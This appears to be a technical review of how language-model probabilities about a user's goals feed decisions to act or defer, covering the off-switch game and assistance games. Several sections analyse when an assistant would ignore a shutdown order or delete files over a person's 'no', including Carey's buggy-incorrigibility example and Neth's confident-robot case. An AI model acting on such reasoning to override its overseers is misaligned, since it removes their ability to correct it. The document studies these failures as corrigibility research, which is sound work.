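# Incoherent language-model probabilities as beliefs about human goals, and the choice between acting and deferring

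## Beliefs about human goals: coherence and calibration

An AI assistant that carries out tasks for a person has to work out what the person wants, and the instruction alone often doesn't make that clear. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to clean up a drive that she shares with colleagues. She may want more space, in which case deleting every old file does what she hoped for. Or she may want only the duplicates gone, in which case the same deletion destroys work that somebody still needs. Whether the assistant should delete now or ask her first depends on how likely each goal is. If there is one chance in a thousand that she wants only the duplicates gone, asking mostly wastes her time, but at one chance in three, few people would delete without asking. So the assistant needs probabilities over her possible goals. Recent systems take them from a language model, whose probabilities are known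 to have faults. They may not add up, may change with the wording of a question, and may be too close to certainty.

A probability here is a degree of belief, and Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change it. Say that three in four people who make this sort of request want space. That gives the assistant a *prior*, its probabilities before it looks at the particular case: 0.75 for space and 0.25 for duplicates. Then the woman adds that the drive is nearly full. The *likelihood* is the probability of that remark under each goal, say 0.6 if she wants space and 0.2 if she wants only duplicates removed. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

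P(space | remark) = (0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

The result, 0.9 for space and 0.1 for duplicates, is the *posterior over goals*, the probabilities an assistant gives to a person's possible goals after seeing what the person said and did. Dividing by the total guarantees that the two numbers sum to one. If somebody instead asks a language model for each number separately, the numbers may not sum to one.

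The same update is simpler in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). The prior odds of 3 to 1 have a log-odds of 1.10. The remark is three times as likely under one goal as under the other, which adds another 1.10, and the sum of 2.20 corresponds to a probability of 0.9. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tests whether language models' probability judgments fit together, scores disagreements in log-odds because a move from 1% to 2% then counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. That is about right for an assistant, since the expected harm from a goal doubles when its probability goes from 1% to 2%.

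### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it follows the three basic rules of probability: every probability is between 0 and 1, a certain truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive possibilities holds is the sum of their probabilities. The last rule, *additivity*, together with the second, implies that the probabilities of an exhaustive list of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1. An assistant violates this requirement if it gives 0.9 to "she wants space" and 0.2 to "she wants only duplicates removed" when exactly one of these must be her goal, because the probabilities sum to 1.1.

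Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the example of someone who assigns 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails for a fair coin. These probabilities are coherent because they sum to one, but neither is correct. However, anyone whose probabilities exactly match the long-run frequencies of heads and tails is also coherent, because those frequencies always sum to one.

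Zhu and Griffiths also cite a proof, by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew, that for every incoherent set of judgments some coherent set lies closer to the true frequencies. The improvement can be small. In the drive example, replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.85 and 0.15 lowers the sum of squared errors by 0.005, whatever the true frequencies are. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the change halves that sum but also lowers a correct 0.9 to 0.85.

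A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things turn out true, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% probability are true. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A model is *overconfident* when its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence warrants.

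A calibrated source can still be incoherent, because calibration is a property of a pool of cases and coherence has to hold within each one. For example, suppose two offices send in equal numbers of clean-up requests. In the first office 80% of people want more space, and in the second 60% do. The rest want only duplicates removed. A model gives exactly those figures when asked about space, but always gives 0.3 when asked about duplicates. Across the pool, 30% of people do want only duplicates removed, so every figure is calibrated. Yet the model's two probabilities sum to 1.1 for each request from the first office and to 0.9 for each request from the second.

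The classic defence of the rules is the Dutch-book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It treats a degree of belief as a price, so someone who believes a claim to degree 0.9 should regard 90 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. An assistant with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.2 about the drive would then pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets, one on each goal. Exactly one pays out, so the assistant loses 10 cents whatever the woman wants. If its beliefs summed to 0.9 instead, a bookmaker could buy the pair from it for 90 cents and collect the dollar, and the assistant would again lose 10 cents. No finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss.

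Critics reply that a person can refuse to bet, and that a friendly bookmaker could use the same incoherent prices to give that person a sure gain. Both replies seem fair against the claim that incoherence must cost money. The assistant cannot refuse to bet, because leaving the files alone is also a choice whose value depends on what the woman wants, but no bookmaker is setting the stakes against it. Its incoherence leads to a worse decision whenever the stray 0.1 falls on the goal that matters, and does no harm otherwise.

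### Getting a probability out of a language model

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. To get from these probabilities of text to a probability about a drive or its owner, researchers must choose a method of *elicitation*, and three are common. They can ask the model to state a number and read "0.1" off its reply. They can ask which goal the woman has and read the probability the model gives to the tokens of each possible answer. Or they can ask the same question a hundred times and count how often the model gives each goal, which is the fallback when a company hides the token probabilities.

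These methods can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains why with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that has learned to give the single best answer should predict heads on every toss, so the token probability of "heads" goes to 1 and a hundred samples contain a hundred heads. If asked for the probability, the same model should write 0.7. A model that merely continues text may give a different figure, which reflects how people write. For example, people seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and language models lean towards describing bananas as green.

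In the drive example, a model that considers space the more likely goal might answer "space" a hundred times out of a hundred. That count would suggest certainty, even though the model may give that goal a probability of no more than 0.7. Wagner and Abend conclude that asking the model to state a number is the only one of these methods meant to measure the probability of an event, but they concede that stated numbers are often badly calibrated.

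Token probabilities also depend on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, varying only this text while holding each answer to a factual question fixed. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The score was below the models' accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and above it in all 20 with the original prompt, so the same models could appear underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt.

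Small models can state confidence well above their token probabilities, the reverse of what Wagner and Abend's coin example would suggest. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small instruction-tuned models on ten-choice exam questions, of which they got 16% to 29% right, and found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same questions. The gap was largest when the token probabilities were spread thinly over the options and the model still stated high confidence. Stated confidence in these cases doesn't seem to reflect that spread.

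Counting how often a model gives each answer can also mislead. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose one of four servers to inspect, giving each an equal chance. Over 1,024 separate calls, it chose server C about 70% of the time and server D about once in a thousand calls. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found a similar gap with coin flips. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could judge quite well whether a set of flips fitted a given bias, but could not produce flips with that bias. Servers, coins and exam questions are all far from human goals, but these results show that "the model's probability" has no meaning until one says how it was obtained.

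Some of the disagreement probably comes from *post-training*, the training that follows next-word prediction. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of helpful replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward score to people's judgments of replies and train the model to produce replies that score well. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) uses a reward that a program can verify, such as whether a sum is right. Wagner and Abend point out that such a reward scores each reply separately, so the model maximises it by putting all its probability on the best reply. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for straying far from the original model.

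Gu and colleagues compared the token probabilities of OLMo3-7B before and after post-training. When asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, the base version gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the post-trained version gave 69% to the digit 3.

### Assistance games, and the missing answer

The standard mathematical model of helping someone whose goal one doesn't know is called an *assistance game*. The best-known version comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter, usually written θ, that only the human observes. Both know the prior over θ, and the assistant learns more about θ by watching the human. In the drive example, θ has two values, the human's moves are the request and the remark about the full drive, and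 the assistant's moves include deleting and asking. The off-switch game, which is used to calculate whether to act or defer, is a smaller, related game.

Because the human and the assistant share a payoff, the human gains by making her goal clear and the assistant gains by finding it out, even though the objective doesn't explicitly reward teaching or learning. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained such an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. When it built the walls too high and the player knocked out one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. They contrast this with RLHF, which rewards single replies that people rate highly and so, they argue, discourages a model from asking what its user meant.

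In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated assistance games and prove that achieving more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best joint payoff is computationally intractable. Everyday requests are also difficult because nobody can list the possible goals beforehand. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it to a vanilla cake for twelve, and adds "no dairy" only after being asked a question. Their assistant records the user's possible goals as plain English sentences and uses a language model to propose, discard and rank them.

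As that last example shows, a goal often has no recorded right answer, unlike most other things people assign probabilities to. A coin toss or an election has a result to check the probability against. The woman with the drive may never say what she meant, and if she looks at the emptied folders and says nothing, she may be content or may not have noticed yet. There may not even have been a fact about what she meant. Ma and colleagues rely on work in cognitive science that says people construct their preferences as they go. If so, a clarifying question may partly determine the goal it was supposed to uncover.

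Experimenters can supply the goal themselves so that they have a correct answer to score an assistant's beliefs against. Ma and colleagues generate conversations from synthetic user profiles. Laidlaw and colleagues pick a house from a dataset as the goal and show it to the human player but not to the assistant. These goals belong to invented people or come from the experimenter, so good calibration on them may not carry over to goals people form themselves.

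One can test coherence without knowing the truth by comparing a model's judgments with each other, as Potash does. If a model gives 0.9 to space and 0.2 to duplicates, one can tell that at least one of the figures is wrong without learning what the woman wanted. A model that gives 0.6 and 0.4 passes the same test, even if the right figures are 0.9 and 0.1.

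## How acting is weighed against deferring to a human

How much a wrong probability matters depends on the decision that uses it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of the choice between acting and *deferring*, which means leaving the decision to the human. Its example is a robot that can disable its own off switch, but the same calculations apply to an assistant that can empty a folder without asking. The results in this paper and those that followed are proofs, worked examples and simulations with invented preferences, and none comes from measuring a language model.

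### The off-switch game

An assistant is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off and do nothing, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to allow or stop it. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and doing nothing is worth 0. She knows U, but the assistant doesn't. As in other assistance games, the two share a payoff, so the best outcome for her is also the best for the assistant.

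The assistant's beliefs about her goal matter here only through the probabilities they give to different values of U. Write E for an average under those probabilities, and π(U) for the chance that she allows the action when it is worth U to her. Acting is worth E[U] and waiting is worth E[π(U)U], because she gets U if she allows the action and 0 if she stops it. Without her, the best the assistant can do is the larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

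Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose that waiting does not itself reduce the payoff and that the human is rational, in the sense that she allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Then Δ is never negative. Waiting yields the larger of U and 0, while acting yields U and doing nothing yields 0, so waiting is at least as good as either for every value of U. It is therefore at least as good on average, however likely each value is. If the assistant gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly the best option, because it is better than acting when U is negative and better than doing nothing when U is positive.

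The proof holds even for a very confident assistant, though its incentive to ask may be tiny. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking has an expected value of 10 and asking her first has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, the expected values are 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking.

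Deferring has value only because the human's choice depends on U. If the switch were pressed at random, waiting would give the assistant a mixture of acting and doing nothing, which can't be worth more than the better of the two. An assistant that is certain of U also has nothing to learn from the human's choice, so waiting can at best tie with the better of acting and doing nothing, and it ties only if she is sure to choose correctly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version of *The Off-Switch Game*, also makes uncertainty necessary for deferring to a human who is not fully rational.

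### The shared drive, with a price on asking

In the drive example, deleting all the old files is worth +10 if the woman wants space and −40 if she wants only duplicates removed. The true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Asking costs 3, for her time and the delay. If she answers correctly, the three options come out like this:

| Option | She wants space (0.9) | She wants only duplicates removed (0.1) | Expected value |
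|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all old files | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 7 | −3 | 6 |

The *prevented loss*, the expected harm that deferring avoids, is 0.1 × 40 = 4. The assistant gives up 3 to avoid it, so asking is better by 1.

Let q be the probability that she wants only duplicates removed. Deleting is worth 10 − 50q and asking is worth 7 − 10q, so asking beats deleting when q is above 0.075. Asking also beats doing nothing, which is worth 0, as long as q is below 0.7. Above 0.7, she is likely enough to refuse that the question isn't worth her time.

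The true probability of 0.1 is close to the lower threshold, so an estimate of 0.07 from the model would lead the assistant to delete without asking. On average that mistake leaves her worse off by only 1, the difference between 6 and 5, but the loss is concentrated in one case out of ten. In that case she loses her files, and in the other nine she is better off by 3 because she doesn't have to answer a question.

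Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, examine what happens to the original result when asking questions burdens the human. They imagine a household robot that asks permission before every small action, such as picking up a mug. It would never do anything unwelcome, but it would ask so often that nobody would keep it. The best assistant will therefore sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking, which counts as a failure to defer by the standard of the original game. They also point out that people judge small actions more reliably than long plans. An assistant can get better answers by splitting its plan into small steps, but asking about each step adds to the human's burden.

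Repeating the game causes a different problem. In Freedman and Gleave's example, one action is worth −1, another is worth +1, and the game lasts 100 rounds. A robot that proposes the bad action and is told to switch off does better to stay on and propose the other action in the next round. They fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the job. The woman with the drive would need this reply too, since she might refuse one deletion but still want the clean-up to continue.

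### When the human can be wrong

So far the woman has always answered correctly. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever her goal is. If she wants space, the assistant gets to free it only with probability 1 − e, and if she wants only duplicates removed, it deletes her files anyway with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 40 × e − 3 = 6 − 13e

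Acting is still worth 5, so deferring loses once e exceeds 1/13, or about 7.7%.

The same calculation works for other actions. Let G be the expected gain from the goals that the action serves (9 here), L the prevented loss (4) and c the cost of asking (3). Acting is better than deferring once e exceeds (L − c)/(G + L). An assistant that is nearly sure of its plan has a small L, so deferring is better only if e is very small. When Rob is 90% sure in the hotel example, L is only 0.5, G is 40.5 and c is 0. Neth finds that Rob should then book without asking if Alice's chance of giving a misleading answer is above about 1.2%.

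One could object that people are wrong about which hotel they want less often than the example assumes. Neth replies that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, because one can always make Rob more confident. People also mishear questions, deceive themselves and sometimes lie about what they want, so an error rate of 1% doesn't seem far-fetched.

It can be right to ignore a human who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a more general result for a robot that receives a series of orders. If the robot's model of the human is correct, the best robot follows every order only if the human is rational. If the human is not rational, the robot does better by working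 out what she wants and acting on that.

Neth accepts this but thinks it undermines the purpose of the game. The original result was appealing because designers did not have to state correctly what people want, since an uncertain assistant would defer anyway. Once the assistant weighs the chance that the human is mistaken against its own prior, someone has to get that prior right, which may be just as hard as stating what people want. This objection seems correct, and it is also why the quality of a language model's goal probabilities matters, since an assistant with a strange enough prior could decide to act despite a clear "no".

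A single error rate is also a simplification, since people don't make every kind of mistake equally often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes grow, with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy her choices are. With β = 10, the woman would refuse a deletion she wanted 27% of the time and allow a harmful one less than 2% of the time. Deferring would be worth about 3.5, less than acting, even though she almost never lets the assistant destroy her files. What makes asking a poor choice here is that she so often refuses help she would have liked.

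Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption about how her errors vary with the stakes, and also the assumption that the assistant's belief follows a bell curve. They treat a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. This lets them handle any belief and any pattern of error with five numbers: the probability that the action is good for her, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and her chance of choosing correctly in each of these cases. The value of waiting is

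P(good) × P(she allows it, if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she allows it, if bad) × average harm

(Their printed theorem has her chance of being right in the last term, but the proof uses her chance of being wrong, which is what the argument needs.)

In the drive example, if she wrongly refuses with probability r and wrongly approves with probability s, the formula makes deferring better than acting when 9r + 4s is less than 1. If she makes only one kind of mistake, deferring is better as long as she wrongly approves less than a quarter of harmful deletions or wrongly refuses less than a ninth of good ones. If she clicks "approve" without reading, then s = 1 and r = 0, and asking her is worth 2, which is the value of acting minus the penalty for asking.

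Even a perfectly rational human can choose badly if she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, while the assistant knows only whether its deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code on version 1.0 is worth +3, and running new code on version 2.0 is worth +5. New code crashes version 1.0, for −5, and old code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, for −1.

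If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. If the human could see both the version and whether the code is old or new, she would refuse exactly the runs that do harm, and always asking would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best policies when the human knows everything the assistant knows. When she knows only some of it, giving her more information can sometimes make the best assistant defer less. The owner of the shared drive may be in a similar position if she knows what she wants but not which of the old files her colleagues still use.

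### Asking for information without promising to obey

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their result to a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, which holds that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. In Good's setting the decision-maker gets the answer and then picks the best option in light of it:

Σ P(answer) × (best expected value given that answer) ≥ best expected value now

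The inequality holds because one can always ignore the answer and do what one would have done anyway.

Neth points out that deferring differs from listening and then deciding, because an assistant that defers must do what the human says. If Alice's error rate is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book no matter what she said. So an assistant that values information does not necessarily value deferring to the human.

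In the drive example, the error rate above which asking the woman is not worthwhile also differs from the rate above which her answer should be ignored. Suppose she says "no" and her error rate is e. Before she spoke, the chance that she wanted space and would say "no" by mistake was 0.9e, and the chance that she wanted only duplicates removed and would correctly say "no" was 0.1(1 − e). Deleting anyway would be the better bet only if 9e exceeded 4(1 − e), which happens when e is above 4/13, or about 31%. Between 1/13 and 4/13, asking her is not worth the trouble, but the assistant should still stop if she volunteers a "no". Above 4/13, an assistant free to decide for itself would delete the files over her objection.

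Good's theorem also assumes that the decision-maker is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that real AI systems might not be certain of this, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable. An agent with any doubt about its own updating can sometimes rationally turn down free information. This matters for an assistant that asks a language model to revise its goal probabilities after hearing an answer. It matters less for an assistant that simply follows the answer, because that requires no updating.

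In the original game, the human's decision is the assistant's only source of information about U, which is another limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant with other sources might learn what it needs from them and decide without her. With the shared drive, it could look up when colleagues last opened each file, which might be a better way to learn about U than asking her.

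### Which errors in belief can change the choice

A language model may supply numbers that aren't coherent probabilities. Suppose the assistant gives each possible goal a weight w, which is zero or more, and the action is worth u if that is the human's goal. It scores acting by adding up w × u over all the goals. If she is rational, deferring keeps the positive terms of that sum and replaces the negative ones with zero, at a cost of c. The difference between the two scores is

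score(defer) − score(act) = (sum of w × |u| over the goals that the action would harm) − c

The sum can't be negative, so when deferring carries no penalty, it never scores below acting. It never scores below doing nothing either, because every term in its own score is zero or more. The weights don't need to sum to one, and both results hold even if they are incoherent or wildly overconfident. Deferring is also never worse than the alternatives under the true probabilities, so an assistant that defers because of bad weights loses nothing by it.

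This protection disappears if asking carries a fixed penalty. If the weights in the drive example have the right proportions, nine to one, but sum to S instead of 1, deleting scores 5S and asking scores 9S − 3, so the assistant asks only if S is more than 0.75. Dividing both scores by S shows that it behaves as if it had coherent probabilities and the penalty were 3/S. With weights of 0.45 and 0.05, S is 0.5 and the effective penalty is 6, so the assistant deletes without asking. If the weights sum to more than 1, the effective penalty is less than 3.

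If asking carries no penalty but the woman errs 5% of the time, only the ratio of the weights affects the choice, because their sum multiplies every term on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Asking beats deleting when the odds that she wants only duplicates removed are better than 1 to 76, so an assistant that rounded a 2% chance down to 1% would stop asking. If asking also carries a penalty of 3, the 5% error rate raises the threshold for that goal from 7.5% to about 9.1%, and both the ratio and the sum of the weights can affect the choice.

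The argument also requires the assistant to score both options with the same weights. A developer could easily violate this condition by asking a language model in one prompt how well deleting would turn out and in another how well asking would. Suppose the first answer reflects a 1% chance that she wants only duplicates removed, and the second reflects a 10% chance. Deleting scores 9.9 − 0.4 = 9.5 and asking scores 9, so the assistant deletes the files even though asking has no penalty and she would always answer correctly. Each score might be a reasonable estimate by itself, but comparing them is meaningless because they use different weights.

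The prevented loss excludes any harmful goal with a weight of zero. If the assistant gives zero weight to every goal that the action would harm, acting and deferring tie when asking has no downside, and acting is better when asking has any downside at all. A model might round a small probability to zero, or nobody might have listed the goal. Evidence can't correct a zero, because a prior of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule. If the assistant had never considered that the woman might want only duplicates removed, it would have to treat her "no" as a mistake.

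A bug can have much the same effect as a missing goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One assistant in ten has a plus sign where the minus should be. It therefore calculates that the action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, and has no reason to follow a shutdown instruction. In the 5% of games where the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since no game is worth more than 2 to her, her expected payoff is negative whatever she does, even if she can tell the assistant to shut down.

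Carey proposes a small, separately checked shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. In this game, hard-coding obedience to the shutdown instruction makes an expected payoff of 0.9 possible. The hard-coding fails if the assistant can avoid reaching the point where the human can give the instruction.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its estimate of the human's goal will follow an order only if at least one goal it considers possible makes that order the best action. In their simulations, robots obeyed too rarely when their models left out some of the things the human cared about, and obeyed more when their models included extra, irrelevant features. They suggest erring towards a richer model, which for the shared drive would mean listing more goals, including unlikely ones.

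Wängberg and colleagues' five numbers don't depend on how the assistant divides probability between goals that the action serves equally well, so errors in that split don't affect the choice. Suppose the woman wants room for either photographs or backups, and deleting old files is worth +10 either way. If she answers equally reliably in both cases, the assistant can get the split completely wrong and still make the right decision. It needs to be careful about the probability it assigns to goals that the action would damage.

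### How unsure an assistant should be

When U can take many values, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the assistant's belief with a normal distribution, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a noisy human and free deferring, they prove that

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to her rises. C is the event that she corrects the assistant by overriding what it would have done alone. The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution, E[π(U)U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the assistant would have acted alone and gained μ on average, and subtracting this from μE[π] leaves −μ times the chance that she stops it. If μ is negative, it would have done nothing, so there is nothing to subtract, and μE[π] equals −|μ| times the chance that she overrides it.

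The term |μ|Pr(C) is the expected value the assistant would lose to her corrections if they were unrelated to U, like the lightning. Because her corrections do depend on U, the assistant also gains σ²E[π′], which is large when it is very unsure of the action's value and she responds strongly to that value. For the noisy human above, the average slope E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β, which is small if she nearly always gives the same answer or if β is so large that her answers are close to random.

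In the drive example, the payoff of deleting has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. For a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a human whose decisions have no noise, σ²E[π′] is 5.66 and |μ|Pr(C) is 1.85. Their difference, Δ, is 3.81, close to the 4 that the two-goal calculation gives before subtracting the penalty for asking. If the human tossed a coin instead, the slope π′ would be zero, she would override the assistant half the time, and Δ would be −2.5.

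Because Δ grows with σ, a designer could make an assistant defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, and a belief that is too narrow makes it defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated how this affects customers. They drew customers' preferences from a bell curve, gave the assistant a noisy estimate of each customer's U, and varied how unsure it remained afterwards. Customers got the most value on average when the belief's spread equalled that of the true posterior. A wider belief increased the incentive to defer but reduced the value, and the reduction was sharper when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

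When there is only one possible action, the human is rational and asking her has no downside, excess doubt does no harm, because deferring is right anyway. It does harm when the human makes mistakes, because the assistant then hands her decisions it could have made better itself. When there are several possible actions, an assistant that has no idea what she wants also can't tell which one to propose. In the drive example, too much doubt loses more value than too little. If a model put the chance that the drive holds files she needs at 0.75, the assistant would leave the drive alone, which is worth 0, while asking is worth 6. If the model put that chance at 0.05, the assistant would delete everything, which is worth 5 on average, although in one case in ten she would lose files she needed.

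## How language-model judgments are turned into a posterior over goals

Deciding whether to delete or ask requires a probability for each thing the woman might want, but a language model produces text. A procedure has to get a list of possible goals, assign a number to each, and update the numbers when she says something new. Researchers have built such procedures in at least four ways, and two of them produce numbers that aren't really probabilities.

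### Asking for the probabilities outright

The simplest procedure is to ask the model for the whole distribution. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a framework for deciding when an assistant should question its user. In the paper's guessing games, the model assigns probabilities across a fixed list of 100 animals or 15 diseases. In its flight-booking task, the model reads which flights a traveller chose in five earlier rounds, then estimates, one feature at a time, how likely the traveller is to prefer a lower value, prefer a higher value or not care. The flight prompt requires the probabilities to sum to 1 and gives 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 as an example.

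If the model follows that instruction, the result is a probability distribution, but the instruction can also hide inconsistent judgments. A model that would have given 0.9 to "she wants space" and 0.2 to "she wants only duplicates removed" has to change at least one figure to comply, and nobody can tell from the final figures that the original ones were inconsistent.

Asking about one feature at a time also loses information. Each flight has eight features, so with three states for each there are 6,561 possible kinds of traveller, far too many to list in a prompt. Eight separate distributions are manageable, but they can't show that a traveller who wants a low price is probably also willing to change planes.

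Once it has a belief b, the assistant works out V(b), the expected value of the best action under that belief. For each answer y that the user might give to a question q, it also works out the belief b_y that it would hold after hearing y. The *value of information* of the question is the expected improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of each question, then asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise acts. In the drive example, a truthful answer raises the expected value from 5 to 9 by preventing a loss of 4, so the question is worth 4 before the assistant subtracts the penalty of 3.

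To get P(y), the model predicts how a user with each possible goal would reply, and the assistant averages the predictions, weighted by its current belief. In the animal game, the model marks every animal "yes", "no" or "maybe" for a question such as whether it lives mainly on land. These predictions are rough likelihoods, which Bayes' rule could combine with the current belief to get the new one. However, Dong and colleagues don't use them for the update. They add the imagined question and answer to the conversation and ask the model for a fresh distribution, so the new beliefs need not be consistent with the old ones. In the flight task, the second prompt also lists the three available flights, which the first prompt leaves out. A shift in belief could therefore come from the flight list rather than the answer.

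An assistant built this way listens and then decides, like the decision-maker in Good's theorem. If the woman gave a vague answer that leaned towards duplicates, but the model's new probability for space were still above 0.8, deleting everything would have a positive expected value and the assistant could go ahead.

### Scoring how well each goal fits

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, start from the correct update and then approximate it. If b_t(θ) is the belief in an intent θ after t messages from the user, the rule is

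b_t(θ) ∝ b_{t−1}(θ) × P(message t | conversation so far, θ)

where ∝ means that one divides by the total afterwards. This is the update that took the drive assistant from 0.75 to 0.9. It needs a list of every intent and a trustworthy probability for each message, and in open conversation neither is available. One could use the model's own token probabilities for the message, but they often change with typos and with the length of the text, which have no bearing on what the user wants.

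The REVOIR method builds its belief from a language model's proposals and scores. In a question-answering task, the model proposes five readings of an ambiguous question. For example, if a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the readings might refer to different versions of the film. In response to a second prompt, the model scores each reading from 0 to 10 for consistency with everything the user has said, where 0 means contradicted, 5 neutral and 10 strongly consistent. REVOIR then scales the scores to sum to 1 and uses them as its belief.

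A consistency score has no fixed relation to a probability, so the resulting posterior depends on how the scores are converted, and the scores alone don't determine which conversion is right. Suppose the remark that the drive is nearly full scores 9 for the goal of freeing space and a neutral 5 for the goal of removing only duplicates. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.64 and 0.36, and the assistant asks what she wants. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also describe the score as a kind of log-likelihood, and one version of their household assistant adds up scores across messages as log weights. If the scores are treated this way, a lead of 4 points means odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The chance that she wants only duplicates removed falls to about 2%, and the assistant deletes without asking.

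Dividing by the total also makes it hard to reach high confidence in any one reading. If one of five readings scores 10 and the others score a neutral 5, its weight is a third. For its weight to reach 0.9, the other four scores would have to add up to about 1.1.

The weights also leave out the prior. The bare request "clean up the drive" fits both of the woman's possible goals, so a model might score each of them 8, which gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If three in four people who make such requests want space, those weights are wrong. The proposal step partly compensates, because the prompt asks for the most plausible readings in order, but the order doesn't affect the weights.

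REVOIR then compares two values:

value of asking = E[value of acting after the answer] − cost of the question − cost of the answer

value of acting = expected reward now + E[reward of a second attempt after a correction − cost of the correction]

The assistant asks the user a question when asking has a higher value than acting. An action's expected reward is the average of how well it would serve each proposed intent, weighted by the probability of that intent. A language model supplies both the probabilities and the ratings of how well the action serves each intent. The model also simulates a user with each intent and writes the answer or correction that user would give. If the user would have no chance to correct the assistant, as when files are deleted without a backup, the value of acting no longer includes the term for later correction.

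In the question-answering task, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the largest weight, whatever the user intended. With weights of 0.64 and 0.36, this chance is 36%. A user who got what she wanted has no reason to correct anything, so the estimate includes some corrections that would never happen. Costs in this task depend only on the number of words, and rewards run from 0 to 1. A wrong answer wastes the user's time but doesn't destroy anything. The general definition allows a cost for a wrong action, and the 40 from the drive example would have to be included in that cost.

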